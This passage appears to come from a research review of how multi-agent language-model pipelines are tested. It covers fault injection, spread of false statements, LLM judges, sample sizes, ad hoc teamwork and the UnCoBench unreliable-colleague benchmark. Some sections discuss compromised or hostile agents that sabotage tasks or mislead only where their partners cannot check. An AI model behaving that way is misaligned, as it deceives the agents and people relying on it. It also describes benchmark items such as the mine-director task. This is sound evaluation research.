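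Arithmetic rules out the other reading. Across six benchmarks, the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a task-level factor of only 1.87. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and teams with a coordinator 53.7%, which gives factors of 1.18 and 1.01.

The confusion is understandable because the paper's original version defined amplification only as the ratio of failure rates and gave its value as 17.2. That version covered 180 configurations of models, layouts and benchmarks. The expanded version covers 260 and gives the two factors separate names.

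The trace-level factor appears to reflect errors in the agents' working, many of which never reach the final answer. Kim and colleagues describe the method only in general terms, so another team would struggle to calculate the factor for its own pipeline. They also assign each layout a single value and apply it to every benchmark. In their statistical model of what predicts success, the factor had no significant effect of its own once the other coordination measures were included. They report that the layouts in which agents communicate had, on average, a 22.7% lower rate of factual errors than the single agent, so a layout can evidently have a trace-level factor of 4.4 and still make fewer factual errors.

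Neither factor is a fault-injection score, because Kim and colleagues planted no errors. Their independent agents exchanged no messages, so one agent's mistake could not spread to another and could only pass unchecked into the combined answer. Comparing a team with a single agent helps a developer decide whether to build a pipeline, but it doesn't show how well the pipeline works when one agent goes wrong.

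A tester could borrow the task-level formula and divide the failure rate with the fault by the failure rate without it, but the largest possible ratio depends on how well the pipeline works without the fault. In Jia and colleagues' tests with GPT-5, MetaGPT solved 99.0% of its tasks without faults, so a fault that made every task fail would multiply its failure rate by 100. Camel solved only 37.8%, so the same fault would multiply its failure rate by 1.6, although retained success would be zero for both pipelines.

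### Four measures for things that fade or leak

Retained success and coverage apply to any fault. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in May, is narrower. Each of its 900 tasks plants something specific, such as a rule or a false statement, and measures what the other agents do with it. The tasks come from software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems.

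| Measure | Formula | Average, best to worst of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction decay rate | turns that break a planted rule ÷ turns to which the rule applies | 0.9% to 10.1% |
| Radioactive tracer durability | deepest layer the planted marker reaches ÷ deepest layer in the workflow | 94.0% to 62.6% |
| Consensus pollution rate | responses that treat a false statement as true ÷ responses exposed to it | 17.7% to 40.3% |
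| Cross-task leakage containment | private markers from one task that appear in the next ÷ all private markers in the first task | 2.6% to 4.9% |

Instruction decay happens when an agent follows its instructions less under pressure from other agents. For example, the writer agent's instructions might forbid quoting a car's driving range without the weather conditions, and the other agents might then urge it to keep the text short. The measure is how many of the writer's turns break the rule. It doesn't capture how soon the writer breaks it or how badly.

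Tracer durability measures how far information travels through the pipeline before it is lost. The tester plants a distinctive string, such as a document's reference code, and looks for it in each agent's output. In the bus pipeline the researcher is layer 0 and the checker is layer 3, so a code that reaches the writer but not the checker scores two thirds. Because the search requires an exact match, an agent that paraphrases the information faithfully counts as having lost it. Exact matching works for a reference code but would give misleading results for a phrase such as "in mild weather".

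Consensus pollution is closest to error coverage, but it counts responses instead of agents, so one agent that sends many messages can make an error look widespread. If the analyst repeats the false range in six messages while the writer and checker each reject it once, the pollution rate is six out of eight, or 75%, although only one of the three receiving agents has adopted the error.

Cross-task leakage is a different kind of spread, in which material from one job turns up in another. For example, a bus manufacturer's confidential bid might appear in a report for the next town. A lower score is better, even though the score's name includes the word "containment". The score also misses leaks in which an agent paraphrases the private information.

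The four models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT 4.1 mini. All are small or dated, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. Qwen preserved significantly more markers than any other model, but it was no better than GPT 4.1 mini or Gemini at resisting false statements. A developer who tested only for lost information would have learned little about how readily the agents pass on false statements.

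Mazumder and colleagues ran Llama on sets of tasks with low, medium and high levels of the pressures the four scores are meant to detect, and all four moved in the expected direction. The link was strongest for consensus pollution, which rose as the false statements became more plausible (a rank correlation of 0.41). For leakage, the correlation was only 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero.

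In the benchmark, the workflow's layout accounted for between 7% and 40% of the variation in tracer durability, depending on the model. With GPT 4.1 mini, markers nearly always got through when every agent could message every other, but they reached only half the workflow's depth, on average, when several branches merged into one agent. The merging agent often dropped a marker that only one of its inputs had carried.

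Part of that difference is built in, since a marker that can go directly to every agent has fewer chances to get lost. Mazumder and colleagues also wrote each task to suit its layout, so the layouts were not compared on identical tasks, although they were balanced for subject and difficulty. Layout had much less influence on consensus pollution, and that effect was significant only for Llama.

### Adopted or only mentioned

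A program can search for a reference code, but a person or a model has to interpret the text to tell reliably whether an agent believes something. If the checker writes "the 150-mile range is wrong", a search for "150-mile range" matches that message even though it rejects the error.

Mazumder and colleagues instruct their judges to assess a response by what it would lead to if someone followed it. The judge lists the response's assumptions, recommendations and next steps, then checks whether any of them depends on the false statement being true. Designing a plan around a colleague's false claim counts as adopting it, however cautious the wording, but reporting the claim or asking for evidence before acting on it does not.

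People still disagree about such cases. In one task, the planted falsehood was that two services communicate over port 8080. An agent that needed to write the firewall rules asked whether traffic on that port ran in both directions. One annotator read the question as doubt, but the final label was adoption because the agent took the port for granted and asked only about the direction of traffic.

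Another falsehood was that a company already kept its encryption keys in HashiCorp Vault. An agent recommended moving to Vault and noted that the current system stored its keys elsewhere. One annotator marked this as adoption because the agent recommended the product in the false statement. The final label was no adoption, since moving to Vault made sense only if the company was not yet using it.

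The paired run can help show whether an agent adopted the falsehood. If the agent also recommends Vault in the run without the falsehood, the recommendation is not evidence of adoption. An unusual false value also helps. An agent might arrive at a range of 150 miles on its own but is unlikely to arrive at 163, so if 163 appears in the draft, it almost certainly came from the researcher's altered notes.

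The judges in this benchmark see one response at a time, without the surrounding conversation. That keeps their task simple, but an agent that accepts the false range and corrects it two messages later is still marked as having adopted it. To measure containment, the tester needs to label the later messages too and follow each agent through the run.

### Can a model do the judging?

Labelling thousands of messages by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model as the judge and check a sample of its labels against people's. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

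kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people labelled 120 responses for Mazumder and colleagues and agreed on 87.5% of them. They would have agreed on about 52% by chance, given how often each answered yes, so their kappa was 0.74.

Two model judges came fairly close to the level of agreement between the two human annotators. On 270 responses, GPT 4.1 mini agreed with the main human annotator 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.69) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 82.2% of the time (0.60). The paper's main text reports a kappa of at least 0.69 for its model judges, but the percentages beside it are for agreement between the two humans. None of these figures cover DeepSeek V4 Flash, the third model, which produced the benchmark's published scores. Mazumder and colleagues chose it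 because it belongs to none of the model families under test.

Jia and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.94 between GPT-5 and human annotators on labels for how agents responded to faults. But GPT-5 also ran half of the systems under test, so it was partly judging its own behaviour. Agreement shows only that the model applies the categories as people do. A category can still be too broad, as the 100% detect rate for blind trust shows.

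Overall agreement can also hide lopsided errors. When GPT 4.1 mini judged 182 responses for broken rules, it agreed with the human annotator on 87% of them, but it missed 19 violations that the annotator had found and reported 4 that the annotator had not. The published agreement and kappa imply that the annotator found about 46 violations in all, so the judge missed roughly two in five.

This kind of error distorts comparisons between pipelines. If a judge catches 59% of real violations and wrongly flags 2.9% of innocent responses, the rate it reports is:

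reported rate = 0.59 × true rate + 0.029 × (1 − true rate)

A pipeline whose agents break the rule in 10% of turns would score about 8.5%. One whose agents break it in 1% of turns would score about 3.5%, mostly from false alarms, so a tenfold difference would look less than threefold. DeepSeek V4 Flash must have had a lower false alarm rate than these examples assume, because it reported violations in only 0.9% of Qwen's turns, but that figure doesn't show how many violations it missed.

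Once people have labeled enough responses to establish the judge's two error rates, a tester can solve the formula to estimate the true rate. The fault-free runs offer an easy check on false alarms. Nobody planted the false range in those runs, so almost every adoption of it that the judge reports there is a mistake.

### How many paired runs are enough

Even with perfect labels, retained success can be misleading, because an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next even without a fault. Suppose a pipeline has an 80% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and solves about 160 in the first fault-free run. If it attempts those 160 again, still without a fault, it will solve only about 128. Retained success is then 80% without any fault, which makes pipeline A's 75% look like a small drop.

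Real benchmarks include tasks that a pipeline almost always solves, so the effect is usually smaller. It is still a concern for MAS-FIRE's single runs, especially those of Camel, which failed most of its tasks even without a fault. The remedy is to calculate retained success for a second fault-free run as well. The fault's effect is the difference between the two figures.

The precision of a score also depends on the number of tasks. With 160 tasks, a retained success of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks on each of two benchmarks, where the margin was typically about 20 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

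In a paired test, the informative tasks are those whose outcome changes. Let b be the share of all tasks that the pipeline solves only without the fault, and c the share that it solves only with the fault, which is mostly luck. The drop in the success rate is b − c. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (b + c) ÷ (b − c)²

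| Solved only without the fault (b) | Solved only with the fault (c) | Drop in success rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 30 points | about 35 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | about 235 |
| 15% | 10% | 5 points | about 785 |

A few dozen pairs are enough to find a fault that wrecks the pipeline, but testing a modest safeguard may take several hundred.

Measuring the silent share takes even more runs, because only failures count towards it. Pipelines A and B each had 40 failures, and their silent shares of 75% and 12.5% are too far apart to be plausibly due to chance. If B's share had been 65%, 40 failures each would have been far too few to tell the pipelines apart. At a failure rate of one in four, collecting 100 failures takes about 400 faulted runs.

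Repeating the same tasks is only a partial substitute for adding new ones. Twenty tasks run ten times each give 200 pairs, which measure luck well but still cover only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem when they analyzed 260 configurations, which came from just six benchmarks. When they allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark, some standard errors grew by a factor of up to 2.9, and several apparent effects were no longer significant.

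Running many comparisons increases the chance of false discoveries. Mazumder and colleagues compared every pair of models on every measure, for a total of 24 comparisons, so they required a p-value below about 0.002 instead of the usual 0.05. By that standard, no two models differed in leakage. A tester who injects 15 types of fault and calculates five scores for each has 75 chances to find a false effect by chance, which is a good reason to choose the main score before the first run.

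## Tests with unfamiliar teammates

A fault-injection test takes agents designed to work together and makes one of them depart from its planned behavior. In research on ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins unfamiliar teammates with no prior agreement on roles or communication. The two problems overlap because once an agent goes off-policy, the agents around it are in effect working with an unfamiliar teammate, even though it still has the same name.

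*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduces the idea with the example of strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist in a park. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check for breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. Stone and colleagues challenge other researchers to build an agent that can cooperate under such conditions, and specify how to compare two attempts.

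### Comparing two newcomers

Suppose the council is choosing between two analyst agents. The tester needs a set of tasks, a pool of possible teammates, and a numerical score for how well a team does a task. The candidates may know what is in the pool, but not which teammates they will get. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Pick a task at random.
2. Draw a team of at least two agents at random from the pool, accepting only a team whose expected score on the task reaches a set minimum (s_min).
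3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, run the task, and add the score to that candidate's total.
5. Do the same with the second candidate, keeping the task and the other teammates the same.
6. Repeat from step 1. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate, for those tasks and that pool.

This resembles a paired run, but the tester swaps the agent under test instead of changing its partner. Removing a team member at random also tests whether a newcomer notices what the team lacks. In robot soccer, Stone and colleagues would expect a good newcomer to become the goalkeeper if the team had none.

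The minimum score keeps hopeless teams out of the test, but it applies to the whole team, so a weak agent can still get in if its teammates are strong. A later paper, *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022), screens each teammate and admits it to the evaluation only if some agent could do well with it. The paper's reason is that partners nobody can work with are improbable in many practical settings, but they are quite possible in a pipeline. If the researcher invents all its sources, the analyst's best move is to stop and raise an alarm, and a score that counts only finished tasks gives no credit for that.

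### What the field assumes

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions that define the problem:

- **No prior coordination.** The agent can't train with its teammates or agree on roles beforehand, though it may know something about them.
- **No control over teammates.** The agent can influence what its teammates do through its own actions, but it can't rewrite how they decide.
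- **A shared goal.** Teammates may have private aims as well, provided these don't conflict with the common task.

Pipelines usually violate the first assumption, because developers fix the roles and message formats in advance. That helps as long as every agent keeps to them. When one agent deviates, the others still rely on the agreed roles and formats, whereas an agent among strangers has no such agreement to rely on. The shared goal is a fair assumption for a partner that is unreliable or faulty, but a compromised agent violates it.

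### Working out what kind of partner it is

Many ad hoc agents use type-based inference. The agent starts with a list of the kinds of partner it might meet and a probability for each. After every observation, it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by how likely that kind of partner was to produce what it saw, then rescaling them to add up to 1.

Suppose the analyst's list has two kinds of researcher. A careful one gets 5% of checkable answers wrong, and a careless one gets 30% wrong. The analyst begins 90% sure that its researcher is careful, then catches two errors in a row:

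- careful: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00225
- careless: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009

The probability of "careless" is now 0.009 ÷ (0.00225 + 0.009), or 80%, up from 40% after the first error. The analyst now expects the next answer to be wrong 25% of the time, up from 7.5% at the start, so a check that didn't seem worth making before may be now. The researcher can win back trust, but it would take five correct answers in a row to bring the probability of "careless" below 50% again.

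The method can only choose among the kinds of partner on its list. A researcher might read web pages perfectly but make up figures from scanned documents, which the analyst can't open. Every answer the analyst can check would then be right. After 20 correct checks, the analyst is more than 99.9% sure that the researcher is careful, and it assumes an error rate of 5% on the scanned documents when the true rate is 100%. Checking more answers from web pages only makes it more confident.

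Adding this third kind of researcher to the list hardly helps, because it looks almost the same as the careful researcher in everything the analyst can check. If the analyst started with a 1% probability for the third kind and 89% for "careful", 20 correct checks would raise the 1% to only about 3%. The analyst needs a different kind of evidence, for example from a tool that can open a few of the scanned documents.

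Rahman and colleagues note that listing every possible type of teammate by hand is often infeasible. Their method generates varied teammates automatically and uses them to train the agent. It counts two teammates as different only if they call for different responses. In their illustration, a player scores by reaching the same landmark as its teammate. Teammates that take different paths to landmark A call for the same response, so practising with them won't prepare a player for one that heads to landmark B. The same rule would help a tester choose partner agents, because ten researcher agents that make the same mistake in different writing styles add little more to a test than one of them would.

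Language models can do some of this inference from a description of a partner's behaviour. In *ReCollab*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) had a model classify partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, from short records of their actions, and found that showing the model example records improved its adaptation. But an agent must also act on what it infers. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), two agents predicted their partners' actions almost equally well, yet the one that kept explicit probabilities acted on its predictions more consistently and duplicated less of its partner's work. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared training methods and found that modelling teammates helped mainly where they had distinct roles. Agents in pipelines also have distinct roles, but this is only indirect evidence about pipelines because the comparison used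 games and agents trained by trial and error.

### Teammates with another goal

Early work on hostile teammates mostly called for research. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, a short position paper without experiments, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) pointed out that an adversary might secretly control a partner. They argued that evaluations must define success for teams in which somebody is trying to make the task fail, and that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from an unskilled partner. Clearer requests might help an unskilled researcher improve, for example, but a hostile one could use them to learn what the analyst checks.

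A year later, in *Cooperation on the Fly*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested language agents in AvalonPlay, a benchmark based on the board game *The Resistance: Avalon*. Four of the seven players are good and three are evil. The evil players know one another, but most of the good players don't know who is on which side. In each of five rounds, a leader proposes a team for a quest, the players discuss and vote on the team, and evil team members then vote to sabotage the quest. One sabotage vote is enough to make the quest fail in the first three rounds, but the last two rounds require two.

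When OpenAI's GPT-4 played every role, teams chosen by leaders on the good side succeeded 64% of the time when players could talk and 69% when they couldn't. But the good side won slightly more games with discussion, 50% against 47%. Each figure comes from 30 games, so discussion may have made no difference. The agents also accidentally told one another false things. For example, one player said another had not been on a quest recently, when that player had just completed one.

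To fix this, Shi and colleagues retrieved the recorded facts for the leader and had it reason by writing a short program, which raised the accuracy of team selection to 83%. But this metric can count a choice as correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In the program printed in the paper, the starting facts imply that players 1, 5 and 6 are evil, but the program miscounts the evil players, declares player 6 good and puts player 6 on the team. A team of four with one saboteur still succeeds in the last round, so the metric would count this as a correct choice. The models are now very old, but a current test that scores only the final result could have the same flaw.

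### The Collaboration Gap

Ad hoc teamwork can also fail when both partners are capable and honest. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Collaboration Gap* with 32 models and a six-by-six maze. Two agents each get a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move before they make it. They can write to each other however they like for up to 50 turns, and another model then extracts the agreed route from the conversation.

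The main score is the fraction of the route completed. If the shortest route is eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75. Each model also attempted mazes alone, once with the full map and once with the two partial maps side by side. The second condition is the important control, because a model that fails it has trouble combining the maps even without a partner.

Half the models solved the mazes nearly perfectly when working alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when given two partial maps instead. When Davidson and colleagues paired each model with a copy of itself, almost all did worse than they had alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes by itself, but two copies of it reached the goal in only 1% of runs. GPT-5 was an exception. Two copies of it scored 0.99, and a manual check showed that their recorded failures came from a coordinate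 format the scoring software didn't recognise.

Pairs of different models usually did worse than two copies of the stronger one, and the result often depended on who wrote first:

| First to write | Partner | Fraction of route completed | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
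| Grok-3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 63% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Grok-3-mini | 0.42 | 18% |

The first messages suggest why. When o3 went first, it defined a coordinate system, gave its position and asked for the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but didn't say how it would refer to squares. When GPT-4.1-mini went first, o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time instead of piecing together the whole map. A capable agent therefore did worse after a poor opening from its partner, even though no move could go ahead without its consent.

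Some misunderstandings went unnoticed by both agents. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one agent gave coordinates with the row first and the other read them with the column first. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which mean the same thing either way, so nothing looked wrong until the agents discussed the squares in between.

Claude Sonnet 4 did better with several other models than with a copy of itself. Two copies scored 0.48, partly because they kept asking each other to confirm the previous move. In some runs they split up to explore, which the scoring software counted as failure. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86 together when Gemini wrote first, higher than either model scored with a copy of itself. Testing an agent only with its own copy can therefore underestimate the agent as well as overestimate it.

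The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its existence. A model working alone planned the whole route and could then review it, while a pair committed to one move at a time and had no separate review, so some of the loss may come from the format rather than from having a partner. A useful control would give one agent both maps and make it proceed move by move with a partner that simply agrees. The models are also more than a year old, and GPT-5's results suggest that the gap on small mazes was already closing for the strongest models.

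### Strangers with different conventions

Researchers have since looked more closely at why capable agents misunderstand each other. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used nine very small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In zero-shot coordination, a branch of ad hoc teamwork, all the agents receive the same reward and meet for the first time in the test.

In the Cat & Dog game, Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. She can also take 1 point and end the game. If the two have agreed what the light means, they can gain 10 every time. If they haven't, using the light gains them nothing on average, since Bob is as likely to guess wrong as right,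 while removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5.

Many of the agents used the light anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, recognised that any meaning was arbitrary but chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took dog to be the natural meaning of "on". Similarly, in the bus pipeline, a researcher might leave the winter range blank to mean "same as in summer", and an analyst might read the blank as "unknown". Paying for the wall corresponds to adding a sentence that explains the blank.

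Stronger models weren't reliably better at this. The small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking relied on the light, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced how often it removed the wall from about 75% to about 5%, even though its copies had no consistent convention to rely on. A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the agents to consistently remove the wall, but it made them too cautious in games that required partners to build a convention as they played.

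*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with newer models. Coding agents had up to two hours to write a program that would play a game with unknown partners, and they could test it only with copies of itself. On one Overcooked layout, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 when paired with themselves and 196 when paired with programs from independent runs. Agents trained by conventional self-play scored 172 and 36 in the same two kinds of pairing. Programs by Fable and GPT-6 Astra also worked well with each other.

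The two results are compatible. Chirra and colleagues used stronger models, gave them time to revise, and tested different games. Weaker models did worse under the same conditions. But the finished programs played without consulting a language model, whereas agents in a pipeline interpret each message as it arrives, as the agents in Cat & Dog did. The newer results show that the best models can design a good strategy for working with strangers, but not that they will follow one during an ordinary task.

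Chirra and colleagues also measured how much an agreed convention helps. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other limited hints, they paired Fable's programs with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. The programs scored 14.9, or 20.3 when Fable had a written description of those conventions, which is close to the 21.1 that two copies of the bot achieve. With other bots, trained on records of human games, the description brought no improvement (18.2 with it and 19.3 without). Agreed conventions help when partners follow them, so a pipeline that relies on them can suffer when one agent stops following them.

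Results from other recent tests differ on how much mixing models matters. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which had isolated models signal words to each other, pairs of different models did consistently worse than pairs of the same model. In Hanabi games reported in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams that combined Grok 3 Mini with the weaker o4-mini scored between what each model scored when teamed with copies of itself, although the evidence is preliminary. *NestRL* (2026) suggests that the partner's flexibility may matter more. Its language-model agent did well when a partner could follow its lead, but struggled when it had to work out which recipes the partner could make.

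### A partner that changes or misleads

Like UnCoBench, all of these tests except AvalonPlay measure how well an agent adapts to a partner that is different but willing to cooperate. Most of the tests also keep the partner the same throughout a task. A partner that is dependable at first but later goes wrong is a different problem, because the evidence of its good behaviour is real but out of date.

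The analyst's probabilities show how harmful that can be. If the researcher gets two of 40 checkable answers wrong, as a careful one would on average, the probability of "careless" falls below 0.01%. If the researcher then becomes careless, the analyst will typically need more than 30 further answers, about ten of them wrong, before it considers "careless" the more likely explanation.

The analyst can react faster if it allows for the possibility that the researcher changes. Suppose it assumes a 1% chance, at each answer, that a careful researcher has turned careless. After a long run of correct answers, the probability of "careless" settles at about 4% instead of approaching zero, and two errors in a row raise it to 60%. This also causes more false alarms, since a careful researcher will sometimes make two errors in a row by chance. It doesn't help against a researcher that misleads only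 where the analyst can't check.

Mirsky and colleagues list adapting to change among the basic tasks of an ad hoc agent and cite work on teammates that change strategy from one interaction to the next. Davidson and colleagues came close to testing a change within a task. In some runs, o3 began a maze with a weak model, and another copy of the weak model then took o3's place. A single opening message from o3 improved the result substantially. Bringing o3 in later to rescue two weak models worked less well, and the longer they had been talking, the less it helped. Because the replacement could read the conversation so far and was trying to help, the experiment shows how long the benefit of a good start lasts but doesn't test whether an agent notices that its partner has gone bad.

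A tester could adapt the procedure of Stone and colleagues to measure how a newcomer responds when a teammate's behaviour changes partway through a task. After drawing the team, the tester would pick a random handoff at which one teammate starts behaving differently under the same name, then run the same task again without the change. In some runs, the changed teammate should stay accurate on everything the newcomer normally checks. The score should count the handoffs before the newcomer changes how it treats that teammate, and include credit for stopping with a warning when no good result is possible.

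## Whether an agent notices a colleague's bad answer

An agent that receives a bad answer first has to notice that something is wrong. It then has to work out what is wrong, get better evidence and revise its earlier conclusions. Huang and colleagues used UnCoBench, their benchmark of unreliable partners, to distinguish these steps.

### Tasks that need every colleague

The agent under test, called the main agent, gathers evidence from five to seven colleagues, each with private records. It must decide whether any of three candidates meets a list of conditions and, if one does, calculate a number for that candidate. At least four colleagues hold facts about the conditions, and at least two hold figures for the calculation.

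A language model invents the scenario. An ordinary program then fills in the facts and checks that the complete evidence leads to exactly one answer. It also checks that the main agent can't skip a colleague. To do this, the program hides one colleague's facts, keeps all the others fixed, and tries every value the hidden facts could take. If the answer never changes, the main agent doesn't need that colleague, and the program rejects the task. (Colleagues who are there only as a distraction are exempt.)

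Finally, a language model writes the task out in prose, and a separate model must solve it three times in a row when given all the records. Of 1,296 candidate tasks, 1,000 passed every check. Since these tasks are solvable, a capable model that gets one wrong most likely had trouble gathering or using the evidence.

In one task, a committee wants to appoint a mine director. Candidates need chartered engineering status, at least 12 years of underground experience, a mine manager's certificate, background clearance from March 2026, and a start date by 1 August. Only Marcus Vance meets all five conditions, so the correct answer is to appoint him, with a relocation package of 60,000 Australian dollars (a grant of 45,000 plus an allowance of 15,000). As a trap, his records also include a background check he failed in April, after passing the one in March.

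Each faulty setting changes the first reply of one necessary colleague:

| Setting | First reply | What the main agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Vance passed the March 2026 check | Use the reply |
| Misaligned | Vance did not pass the April 2026 check | Notice the month and ask about March |
| Incomplete | Vance has between 5 and 30 years of experience | Ask for the exact figure, which is 17 |
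| Missed | None | Ask again |

The misaligned reply is true but concerns the wrong month, which it names explicitly. An agent that overlooks the month concludes that nobody qualifies and rejects the right candidate. The program confirms that every misaligned reply would change the answer if the agent relied on it, and that every incomplete reply is insufficient to determine the answer.

### Thirteen models with one bad colleague

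Huang and colleagues ran 13 models on all 1,000 tasks in all four settings. These eight show the range:

| Main agent | Reliable | Misaligned | Incomplete | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1% | 45.5% | 90.5% | 51.9% |
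| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4% | 11.6% | 64.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 7.7% | 47.5% | 76.1% |

The best score on misaligned evidence came from Hy4, an open-weight model from Tencent, so the skill isn't confined to closed models.

On 702 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded with reliable evidence but failed with misaligned evidence. The reverse happened on only 4, so chance variation between runs explains very little of the drop in its performance.

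Missing replies lowered most models' scores by only 0.2 to 3.3 points, probably because an agent can't mistake silence for an answer. Muse-Glimmer-30B was the exception and lost 47 points. The losses from incomplete replies generally fell in between, perhaps because an agent notices that a figure is too vague only when it tries to use it.

The task was much harder when the faults were combined. When one colleague gave misaligned evidence, another left out a value and a third missed the request, the six models that Huang and colleagues plotted scored between 5.8% and 45.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6%. For these two models, the faults did more damage together than their separate effects would predict. If each fault had removed the same share of successes as it did alone, Gemini would have scored about 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 35%.

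Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, scored 13.5% with all three faults and 7.7% with misaligned evidence alone. It also used about two more rounds per task (a round is one action by the main agent, in which it may question several colleagues at once). The obvious faults may have prompted it to look harder at the less obvious one.

Several colleagues with the same fault also caused more trouble than one, though not always. Gemma's score on misaligned evidence fell from 11.6% with one such colleague to 0.2% with three. GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell from 96.2% with one silent colleague to 70.3% with three, but it handled three incomplete replies as well as one.

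### Failing to notice or failing to repair

In saved conversations involving a misaligned colleague, Claude Opus 5 went back to a colleague to correct the evidence in 90.8% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 13.3%. Each rate is within about a point of that model's accuracy, which suggests that the models differed mainly in whether they followed up. This isn't proof, because the follow-ups and the correct answers could have occurred in different tasks. For DeepSeek, only 7.3% of the conversations show it recovering the right fact and then answering correctly, which is about half of its successes.

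Claude Opus 5 got its result by questioning selectively. With reliable colleagues, it and GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 2.18 rounds. With misaligned evidence, Claude averaged 3.99 rounds and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.06. When a reply was missing, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.97 rounds and Claude 3.24. GPT-5.6 Sol's extra rounds included an average of 1.46 per task spent only waiting. It kept trying to get a missing answer but was much less likely to question an answer it had received.

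A missing follow-up could mean that the model didn't notice the problem, or that it noticed but didn't know what to do. To separate these explanations, Huang and colleagues replayed conversations up to the faulty reply, then added one of four levels of hint or no hint at all. None of the hints gave away the answer.

| Hint | What it tells the agent | What it might be in the bus pipeline |
|---|---|---|
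| Existence | One earlier exchange needs attention | "Something you received needs another look" |
| Location | Which exchange it is | "It is the researcher's reply about range" |
| Diagnosis | What is wrong with it | "That range applies only to mild weather" |
| Action | What to do about it | "Ask the researcher for the winter range" |

The experiment covered six open-weight models, but not GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. When the evidence was misaligned, more specific hints brought four of the six close to the scores they got with reliable colleagues. One of the four was Gemma 4 31B, which had solved only 11.6% of the tasks without help. These four could carry out the repair but hadn't recognised that they needed to, or hadn't worked out what to ask.

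The other two, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B, stayed far below their reliable scores even when the hint included exact instructions. They must have gone wrong later, either in making the request or in using the corrected evidence. With incomplete replies, all six models came close to their reliable scores once they had the full instruction. With missing replies, five needed no hint, and Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered most of its loss once it was told which request was still open.

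The most specific hint makes the repair test easier, because an agent can ask about March without understanding why April was wrong. The hints also came only after bad replies, whereas a real monitor would sometimes raise a false alarm. A fuller experiment would give the same hints after good replies too and count how often the agent abandoned a correct answer. The placement of a hint may also matter. In tests with failed software tools instead of colleagues, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that models could respond differently to the same guidance depending on how it entered the conversation.

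A general warning before the task had very little effect. Huang et al. added the sentence "Some role agents may be unreliable" to the main agent's instructions and reran four of the weaker models. With a single faulty colleague, no score moved by more than 2.2 points. The largest change was with all three faults together, when Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 13.5% to 18.9%. The warning doesn't specify which colleague to doubt or what to look for, and the agent still has to compare each reply with the question. Whether the warning would help stronger models is unknown.

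### False claims in a discussion

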